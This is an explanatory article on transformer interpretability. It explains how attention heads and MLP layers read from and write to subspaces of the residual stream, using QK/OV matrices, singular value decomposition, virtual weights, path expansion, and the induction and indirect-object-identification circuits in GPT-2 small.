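# How transformer components read from and write to subspaces of the residual stream

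## What does it mean to read from and write to the residual stream?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and predicts the next small piece. Many parts of the network contribute to that prediction, and they pass results to one another only through shared lists of numbers, one for each position in the text. Researchers call such a list the residual stream. A part reads from the stream when it computes something from the numbers in the list, and it writes to the stream when it adds its result to those numbers.

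This arrangement complicates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Every part of the network reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so a researcher can't tell which parts affect each other just by tracing connections. Those effects depend on direction, because each part responds to only some combinations of the numbers in the stream.

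### From tokens to predictions

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding is a table that maps each token to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research. GPT-2 small then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

The token vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). GPT-2 small has twelve layers, with twelve attention heads in each.

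An attention head moves information from one position to another. At every position it computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. One more matrix expands the average back to 768 numbers, and the head adds the result to the stream at the current position. (Researchers usually multiply a head's four weight matrices into two, the QK matrix for where it attends and the OV matrix for what it moves.)

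The MLP works on one position at a time and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. As *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) explains, each neuron reads a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and writes by adding a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

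After the last layer, the unembedding matrix reads the stream and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The model assigns higher next-token probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

### The stream as a sum

Attention heads and MLPs never overwrite the stream. They only add to it. If a layer receives the vector $h$, its attention heads turn it into $h' = h + \text{Attn}(h)$, and its MLP turns that into $h' + \text{MLP}(h')$. Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives one long sum, which Wang writes for position $i$ as

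$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i).$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\text{emb}$ and $\text{pos}$ are the two starting vectors, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ wrote at that position. The sum runs over all components before the point where the stream is read.

Each attention head can be treated as adding its own vector to the residual stream. The standard description of attention stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head and summing the heads' separate outputs gives an identical result. So the final residual stream vector in GPT-2 small, ignoring constant bias terms, is the sum of 158 vectors: two from the embeddings, 144 from heads and 12 from MLPs.

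At any point, the equation divides the stream's contents exactly into contributions from known sources. But each $\Delta_c$ is the output of a nonlinear computation on the earlier state of the stream, so deleting one term would change many of the later ones. The equation also leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector every time a component reads it.

*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) proposed the DenseNet, an image recognition network with a direct connection between every pair of layers. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers concatenated, rather than added together as in a residual stream. A network of $L$ layers therefore has $L(L+1)/2$ direct connections, where a plain stack has $L$. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, counting attention and MLPs separately. Connected this way at full width, it would have 300 connections,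 and its last block would take in 18,432 numbers per position instead of 768. DenseNets keep the computation manageable by making each layer very narrow.

More importantly, if the outputs were concatenated, a layer's weight matrix would have a separate block of weights for each one, so the layer could use the third output and ignore the seventh even if the two vectors were identical. Because the outputs are summed instead, the matrix applies the same weights to all of them. It can weight one component's output more heavily than another's only if the two components write in different directions.

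Adding vectors can also lose information. The 2016 paper warned that summation may impede the flow of information, and the journal version, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), explained that two inputs can't be recovered exactly from their sum. This is true of two arbitrary vectors, but if the writers keep to different directions, a reader whose weights suit those directions can recover both inputs. Transformers depend on this possibility.

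### Where the picture comes from

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the description of the residual stream as a communication channel. They chose it because the stream does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. According to their contribution notes, they were inspired partly by Nelson Elhage's evidence of neurons that seemed to do "memory management", clearing out what other components had written.

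In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues credit the mathematics to earlier work. They trace the additive stream back to LSTMs and highway networks, and to the residual networks that followed. They credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same expansion of a transformer into separate paths. A writer known as Nostalgebraist had already used the stream's linear structure in the logit lens, which applies the unembedding partway through the model to see what it would predict at that point. The verbs "read" and "write" also have a precedent, since Huang and colleagues wrote in 2016 of layers that read a state from the layer before and write to the layer after. The 2021 paper claims as its contribution the use of these observations to reverse-engineer models.

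### A stream of four numbers

A few terms from linear algebra make reading and writing precise. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. A subspace is the set of all vectors one can build by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors; a single vector gives a line. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part inside the subspace and drops the part orthogonal to it. Papers on transformers also use "linear projection" more loosely, for multiplication by any matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its outputs span.

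The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i s_i \, a_i b_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) takes the dot product of the incoming vector with an input direction $b_i$, multiplies it by a gain $s_i$, and writes that multiple of an output direction $a_i$. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, use the SVD to separate a head's weights into individual signals.

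Suppose a stream has only four numbers. Writer 1 can add multiples of $w = (1,1,0,0)$ and writer 2 can add multiples of $u = (0,0,1,1)$. If writer 1 adds $3w$ and writer 2 adds $5u$, the stream holds $3w + 5u = (3,3,5,5)$. Three readers each take a dot product with it.

| Reader | Response to one unit of $w$ | Response to one unit of $u$ | Reading of $(3,3,5,5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
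| B = (1, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| C = (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Reader A has weights on the first two coordinates, where writer 1 puts its output, yet it reads zero. It subtracts the second number from the first, and $w$ always raises both equally, so A would still read zero if writer 1 added three hundred units instead of three. Reader C uses the same two coordinates and responds strongly. Sharing coordinates is not enough for a reader to pick up a writer's output, because the response depends on the angle between their directions.

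The two middle columns fully describe which writers affect which readers in this small system, and we can fill them in before any writer writes anything. Each entry is the product of a reader's weights and a writer's weights, the smallest possible case of what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights.

Reader B's 13 combines contributions from both writers, and B's reading alone is not enough to separate them, because five units from writer 1 and four from writer 2 would also give 13. C's reading makes this possible. Dividing its 9 by 3 gives writer 1's three units, which leaves ten of B's 13 for writer 2, or five units. Projecting $(3,3,5,5)$ onto the line through $w$ also isolates writer 1's contribution, $(3,3,0,0)$.

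The separation lasts only while no other writer disturbs it. Suppose a third writer adds two units of $(1,-1,0,0)$, changing the stream to $(5,1,5,5)$. A now reads 4, but C's reading also rises from 9 to 11, even though writer 1's output hasn't changed. The rise in C's reading is interference from a signal that is useful to A.

### Two circuits with known answers

To test claims about communication in real models, researchers need cases where they already know which components work together. Two circuits (small sets of components that jointly produce one behaviour) have become standard cases.

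The simpler one is induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the rule that if B followed A earlier in the text, B is likely to follow the next A. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more probable. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it. At "sat", that head writes into the stream that the preceding token was "cat". The induction head computes its keys from the stream, so its key at "sat" contains this information. At the second "cat", the query matches that key, so the head attends to "sat" and its output raises the logit of "sat".

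One layer of attention cannot do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the first "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common at the start, so an earlier head has to add some. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. They also showed that the heads work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the heads do not rely on a memorized table of likely word pairs.

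For larger models, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on such random sequences. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's logit. A head can pass this test even if no one has traced how it gets its keys. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. When they disabled the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

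The second circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy on the same task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name is more probable than every other token.

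The main path through the circuit has three stages. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

| Type of head | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | marks the name as a repeat and records where it first stood |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
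| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |

Wang and colleagues found these links by path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with the output that head gave on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement reach a chosen receiver only along paths that pass through no other head. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, the link mattered.

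Part of what the inhibition heads write identifies the repeated name, and a larger part indicates where that name first occurred. The evidence comes from replacing the heads' outputs and measuring the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which normally averages about 3.55. Outputs with the right position but a random name lowered the difference to 2.45. Outputs with the right name but the opposite position lowered it to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. The heads therefore mostly write which position to avoid, such as that of the second name, and less about John in particular.

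This circuit also contains induction heads. As usual, they read the output of previous-token heads, but here their own output serves as an additional signal of position and repetition.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and it retains 87% of the model's average logit difference when every other head is knocked out. But it doesn't fully explain how the model does the task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. The study left the MLPs intact, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

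The induction and indirect object identification (IOI) circuits are useful test cases because the links between their heads are already documented. Together they contain an example of each way a head can receive input from another head, which is why Merullo and colleagues chose them: previous-token heads reach induction heads through the keys, duplicate-token heads reach inhibition heads through the values, and inhibition heads reach name movers through the queries. Wang looks for the same heads in a map built from weights alone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the IOI circuit as an outside check on its method because other researchers had already established what each head does.

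## How does a component use only part of the stream?

Each attention head in GPT-2 small computes with vectors of 64 numbers, while the residual stream has 768, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream. An MLP layer is not limited in this way. Each of its neurons reads only one direction, but together they can read the whole stream.

### Four matrices in a head

Three of a head's four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each map a 768-dimensional stream vector to a 64-dimensional one. The fourth, $W_O$, maps a 64-dimensional vector back to 768 dimensions. Leaving aside bias terms and normalization, the query at position $i$ is $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and each position $j$ up to $i$ has a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head divides the scores $q_i^{\top} k_j$ by 8 (the square root of 64) and applies softmax to get the attention weights $A_{ij}$.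 It then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$.

Each entry of the query is the dot product of $x_i$ with one row of $W_Q$. A vector orthogonal to all 64 rows therefore contributes nothing to the query. If the rows are independent, such vectors fill a subspace of 704 dimensions, and other components can write anything there without changing the query. Each of the stream's 768 entries usually still affects the query, because the vectors in this subspace are combinations of entries whose contributions cancel out.

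$W_K$ and $W_V$ also have 64 rows each, so the head can respond to up to 192 directions, 64 at the current position through the query and 128 at the positions it attends to. It can write in at most 64 directions, because its output is a weighted sum of the 64 columns of $W_O$.

### Why only the products matter

The short vectors are intermediate results, and the equations simplify without them. Elhage and colleagues substituted the definitions of the query and key into the score:

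$$q_i^{\top} k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j .$$

The attention weights are single numbers, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum in the head's output:

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, compares two stream vectors to determine where the head attends. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, maps the stream vector at position $j$ to the vector the head would write if it attended only to that position. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream.

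The products $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are both 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64. Applying $W_{OV}$ to a vector is the same as multiplying the vector by $W_V$, which gives 64 numbers, and then using those numbers to weight the columns of $W_O$. The result therefore always lies in the span of those 64 columns. The same argument works for $W_{QK}$ with the columns of $W_Q^{\top}$.

The trained attention heads in GPT-2 small use the full rank that their 64 dimensions allow. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) measured a rank of 64 for their QK matrices and 65 for their OV matrices. The OV rank is one higher because the paper folds the bias terms into the matrices, and the output bias is a constant vector that never passes through the head's 64 dimensions.

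These products are tools for analysis that remove an arbitrary choice in the separate matrices. Models don't compute them when they run. Each product has 589,824 entries, six times as many as its two factors combined, and Elhage and colleagues call the idea of computing them this way "horribly inefficient".

A head with one internal dimension can illustrate that choice in the four-number stream from the earlier example. Its value row is $(2,1,0,0)$ and its output column is $(0,0,1,1)$. If it attends only to a position holding $(3,3,5,5)$, its value is 9 and it writes $(0,0,9,9)$. Doubling the value row and halving the output column changes the value to 18, but the head still writes $(0,0,9,9)$.

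With 64 dimensions there is much more freedom. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $S$, one can replace $W_V$ with $S W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O S^{-1}$. The product is unchanged, because

$$(W_O S^{-1})(S W_V) = W_O W_V .$$

Queries and keys allow a similar change, although models that rotate them to encode position allow less of it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, notes that reordering the heads in a layer also leaves the result unchanged. $W_O$ and $W_V$ together hold 98,304 numbers, while a 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64 has 94,208 degrees of freedom. The difference of 4,096 is the redundancy in the parameter count, and it equals the number of entries in $S$.

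A single entry of a head's query or value vector therefore has no meaning by itself, since a different choice of $S$ would give different entries and the same model. Measurements that depend on this choice can mislead. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied each head's query weights by a constant and divided its key weights by the same constant. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its gradients (how fast the model's error changes as each weight changes) did not. Some methods for removing unimportant heads rank them by gradient size. In one sentiment classifier, such a method chose different heads in the two equivalent versions for four of the 22 removals. After the removals, one version reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would give.

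That was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and Kim chose the rescaling deliberately. Ordinary training leaves the paired weights only slightly unbalanced. In eight public models, Kim could even them out with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But even the mildest rescalings Kim tried changed some rankings.

### Neurons and MLP layers

Each neuron in GPT-2's MLP reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one, so its read and write maps each have rank one. In neurons that appear to do "memory management", the write direction is nearly opposite to the read direction. Each neuron in a Llama-style model reads from two directions and writes to one. It has two input vectors, applies a nonlinear function to one of the two responses, and multiplies the result by the other response.

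A whole MLP layer can read from and write to the entire residual stream. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so its input matrix has 3,072 rows, and any 768 independent rows are enough to respond to every direction in the 768-dimensional stream. The 3,072 readings depend on one another because they all come from the same 768 numbers, but the layer doesn't have to miss any direction. Its output matrix can also write to every direction. An MLP's interface is low-rank only for one neuron or a small group of neurons; for example, ten GPT-2 neurons read from at most ten directions and write to at most ten.

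An MLP also doesn't reduce to a single product like $W_{OV}$. The nonlinear function between its two matrices acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before it gives a different result from mixing them after. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing weights at lower precision, points out that for the same reason, a rotation that could be absorbed into a head's weights can't be fully absorbed into an MLP's. Neurons are therefore fixed units of the computation, unlike the 64 internal dimensions of a head.

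### Singular vectors as read and write directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a head a set of directions that doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of $S$, because it starts from the product. Applied to the OV matrix, it gives

$$W_{OV}\, x = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, a_k\, (b_k^{\top} x) .$$

The head reads along the directions $b_k$ and writes along the directions $a_k$, with gains $s_k$. In the QK matrix, both sets are read directions, one for the current position and the other for the position it is compared with. A pair of directions raises the attention score when both readings are large and have the same sign.

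The decomposition always exists, but its individual directions may mean little. If two gains are equal, rotating the two write directions within their plane and the two read directions to match gives an equally valid decomposition. If the gains are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can mix the directions thoroughly. The SVD also gives only orthogonal directions, so a head that used a hundred overlapping directions for a hundred kinds of information would still be decomposed into 64 orthogonal ones.

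Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the directions correspond to anything recognizable. Millidge and Black (2022) multiplied singular vectors from the weights of GPT-2 models by the unembedding and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. Many vectors gave lists with an obvious theme, but the vector with the largest gain often gave only very common words.

A list of tokens can look coherent without affecting what the model does, so later work added interventions. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) studies CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space. It takes the rank-64 OV matrices from the last four layers of CLIP's image network and describes each write direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases. For one head, the phrases for the top direction were shades of red and red objects. Another head's top direction combined "two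 girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which share only the number two.

They then edited the model by changing the gains. One test used photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land. Setting the gains of background-related directions to zero raised accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of images. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered both figures slightly. This is good evidence that the labels captured something the model uses. However, the same method did little to suppress unsafe content. Given an unsafe caption, the edited model retrieved the safe image 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%. Some directions were also hard to describe, even with 50 phrases. CLIP is a favourable case because its output space already contains text that can serve as labels.

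Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask on the language model GPT-2 small that could turn each singular direction of each head and MLP up or down while keeping the output close to the original. On the indirect object identification task, about 9% of the directions were enough for 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. The retained directions worked better than an equally simple selection of those with the largest gains.

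The 9% figure may leave out directions that the model needs to work at all. For the OV and MLP matrices, the researchers fed the other directions activations from a prompt with a different answer instead of deleting them, so the experiment finds only the directions that carry the difference between two prompts. Results also varied by task. The masked model's exact-match score was 0.77 on indirect object identification but only 0.33 on a task about choosing a larger number.

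Within name-mover head 9.6, the researchers found directions that seem to have separate roles. The first responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a sequence than to later ones. The seventh was positive on names and negative on words like "went" and "gave", and the 28th responded to names. These labels are based on how strongly the directions responded to example sentences, and the researchers say they haven't yet established what each direction causes.

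### How much of the rank real text uses

A head can have 64 read directions with sizeable gains and still make no use of some of them, if the stream hardly varies along those directions. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, looked for such directions in QK matrices. Suppose every position gives the same reading on the key side of a pair. The pair then adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query, and the softmax cancels it, however large the gain. They therefore scored each pair by its gain multiplied by a measure of how much real tokens vary on both sides:

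$$I_k = s_k \sqrt{\text{Var}_{\text{query},k} \cdot \text{Var}_{\text{key},k}} .$$

RoBERTa is a 12-layer language model, trained in this experiment to answer questions. Keeping an average of 29 of the 64 pairs per head in its last four layers lowered its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, from 83.01 to 82.85. Those heads evidently needed, on average, less than half of their query-key rank for this task.

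Other layers needed far more rank. The same procedure on layers 4 to 7 cut the score to about 52. In an image classifier, even mild truncation of the layers that looked safest to truncate lowered accuracy from 81.08% to 77.94%. Some heads have spare rank, but this isn't true of heads in general. The experiments didn't truncate OV matrices.

On a second set of questions, plain SVD, which ranks pairs by gain alone, kept roughly ten more pairs per head in layers 4 to 7 but scored 20.73, against 59.77 for the ranking that included variation. Large gain by itself is therefore a poor sign of importance, and directions with small gains may also matter. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the weights of trained transformers with random matrices and found clear differences among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The directions associated with these differences overlapped with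 those along which real activations vary.

### What a whole attention layer writes

The 64-dimension limit applies to each head separately. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, so if their write subspaces didn't overlap, they would fill the 768 dimensions exactly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how much of this space attention layers use on real text. They collected 10 million output vectors at a time, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the resulting table. Their measure, the effective rank, is

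$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

If the vectors vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is 100. If some of those directions are weaker, it is lower. Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and for the stream itself. The exact figures for middle layers vary considerably:

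| Model and text | Stream width | Attention output | MLP output | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

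Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. In the last two rows, the stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output, so the stream is not always close to full rank.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the middle attention layer's output raised the model's prediction error, and restoring only the strongest 39.1% of the output's directions undid more than 99% of the increase. Achieving the same recovery for the MLP output took 95.3% of its directions. The researchers attribute much of the concentration in attention output to the output matrices, which shrink some directions of the heads' combined results, and suggest that heads also overlap in where they write. An attention layer therefore writes to a much broader subspace than any one of its heads, but still adds very little in many directions.

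### When heads share their keys and values

In GPT-2 every head has its own four matrices. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer in groups of four, with 128 dimensions per head and a stream of 4,096. For head $h$ in group $g$, the products become

$$W_{QK}^{h} = (W_Q^{h})^{\top} W_K^{g}, \qquad W_{OV}^{h} = W_O^{h}\, W_V^{g} .$$

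Each product still has rank at most 128, but the four heads of a group now take their values from the same 128-dimensional subspace. If another component writes into that subspace, its output enters the values of all four heads. The heads can still attend to different positions. Each also writes through its own output matrix, so the singular vectors of their products can differ.

Sharing also limits how much of the stream the whole layer can use for its keys and values. With eight value matrices of 128 dimensions each, the values of all 32 heads together can depend on at most 1,024 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, and the same limit applies to the keys. Queries can still read from all 4,096 dimensions, and outputs can still write to all of them. In GPT-2 small, the keys and values can each depend on all 768 dimensions. Grouped-query attention doesn't seem to explain the low effective rank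 of attention outputs, though, because Wang, Ge and colleagues found it in models both with and without grouped-query attention.

Sharing a value matrix also reduces the freedom to change coordinates. A change to the shared matrix must be undone in the output matrix of every head in the group, so *GaugeQuant* counts one free rotation per group, where GPT-2 would have one per head. Kim reaches the matching conclusion for gradients, that one can rescale shared groups independently but not the individual heads within them.

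In multi-head latent attention, introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a matrix $W_D$ shared by all heads first compresses the stream into a shorter vector. Each head then uses its own matrices to compute its values and most of each key from that vector. A head's OV matrix is therefore a product of three factors, $W_O^h W_U^h W_D$, where $W_U^h$ turns the compressed vector into that head's values. Heads can read different parts of the compressed vector, but no head's values can depend on a direction of the stream that $W_D$ discards.

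## How can one matrix connect components many layers apart?

A component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 10, because the later component applies its weights to a sum that still contains what the earlier one wrote. Multiplying the two components' weights gives the strength of this effect. The stream of four numbers already contains an example. Put readers A, B and C in the rows of one matrix, put the write directions $w$ and $u$ in the columns of another, and multiply:

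$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\1&0&2&0\\2&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\\3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is the table of responses from that example. Multiplying it by the amounts written, 3 and 5, gives the readings 0, 13 and 9.

The entries of this product are virtual weights. In general, if component $a$ writes through the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}^{a}$ and a later component $b$ reads through the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}^{b}$, the virtual weights from $a$ to $b$ are

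$$W_{\text{in}}^{b}\, W_{\text{out}}^{a}.$$

For two MLP layers in GPT-2 small, the virtual weights form a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with one entry for each pair of neurons. Its rank is at most 768, the width of the stream, so training can't set its 9.4 million entries independently. An attention head has three input matrices, for queries, keys and values, so it has three sets of virtual weights from each component that writes to the stream.

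### What the layers in between change

Suppose component $a$ writes the vector $\Delta$, and everything else in the stream adds up to $r$ by the time $b$ reads it. Then

$$W_{\text{in}}^{b}(\Delta + r) = W_{\text{in}}^{b}\Delta + W_{\text{in}}^{b} r .$$

The first term contains no weights from the layers in between, so apart from the rescaling by layer normalization, it doesn't depend on how many of those layers there are.

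The layers in between can still respond to $\Delta$, in which case part of $r$ exists only because of $\Delta$. In the four-number stream, suppose a middle component takes the stream's dot product with $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0)$ and writes $-w$ multiplied by the result. When writer 1 adds $3w$, the middle component reads 3 and adds $-3w$. Reader C then receives 9 directly from writer 1 and −9 through the middle component. The virtual weight from writer 1 to C is still 3, but the net effect is zero. Neurons that clear out what other components have written would act like this. A large virtual weight therefore guarantees a direct contribution whenever the writer is active, but not a net effect.

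A signal can pass through or skip each of GPT-2 small's 24 blocks, which gives $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, routes from the embedding to the unembedding, all but one of them indirect.

For the effect of a head's output $a$ on the logits, Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the split as

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, a + W_U R(a),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and $R(a)$ is what the later layers compute after receiving $a$. Direct logit attribution keeps only the first term. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a Sudoku-style grid. One head attends to placements in the middle columns. Its direct effect was to lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of missing digits.

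The researchers also replaced the outputs of such heads with their averages, which tests the total effect through all routes. When they did this to the head that handles columns 4 to 6, the logits of illegal placements in those columns rose by 1.43, while those in a control comparison fell by 0.17. In this case, the total effect agrees with the direct effect.

A direct virtual weight applies only within one position. Kamath and colleagues (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) point out that any influence between positions has to pass through attention. Some influence within a position also passes through attention, because a head can attend from a position to itself.

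### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

Multiplying out all of a model's weights in this way turns the model into a sum of paths from input to output. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The simplest useful case has one layer of attention heads and no MLP, leaving aside biases, normalization and positions. Let $t_j$ be a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the token at position $j$ and 0 for all others, so that $W_E t_j$ is that token's embedding. After the attention layer, the stream at position $i$ is

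$$x_i = W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j ,$$

and applying the unembedding to each term gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

The first term is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can represent only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms is a path from a token through one head. The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is how much full attention to one token would change another token's logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries per head. A second matrix of the same size, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the attention score for each pair of tokens.

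Reading these tables, Elhage and colleagues often found mistakes that would puzzle someone who saw only the model's outputs. One table determines where a head attends and another what it adds, so the head can't handle each combination of three tokens separately. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

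The logits are still not a linear function of the tokens, because the attention weights $A^h$ also depend on the tokens, through the softmax. If we ran the model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second time, the logits in the second run would be linear in the tokens.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models small enough to follow this sum to the end. The task was a symbolic version of indirect object identification with six names, and the stream had eight numbers. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about one half. With two heads it was always right. One head mostly raised the logits of both names, and the other mostly wrote the difference between the correct name and the wrong one. Adding the two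 gives

$$(\text{correct} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{correct} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{correct}.$$

The division of labour wasn't perfectly clean, since the second head also wrote somewhat in the direction of the sum.

### Adding a second layer

A head in the second layer reads a stream that already includes the outputs of the first. If it attends to position $j$, it receives the embedding of the token there plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote there. Substituting one layer's equation into the next gives three groups of terms:

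$$\begin{aligned}\text{logits}_i ={}& W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h} \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j \\ &+ \sum_{h_1,h_2} \sum_k \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ik}\, W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_k .\end{aligned}$$

The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers, and the last sum runs over every pair of a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$. With twelve heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. An attention-only model with twelve such layers would have $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion.

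This expansion treats the attention weights as fixed, but the second layer's weights depend on what the first-layer heads wrote. The expansion of the logits therefore leaves out much of what makes two layers more powerful than one. Capturing this dependence requires expanding the attention scores as well.

### How an earlier head changes where a later one attends

A head's score for positions $i$ and $j$, before division by 8, is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK} x_j$. Suppose an earlier head wrote $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ at these positions, and let $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{x}_j$ be the rest of the stream there. Substituting $x_i = \bar{x}_i + \Delta_i$ and $x_j = \bar{x}_j + \Delta_j$ splits the score exactly into four terms. Wang derives this split for any pair of heads.

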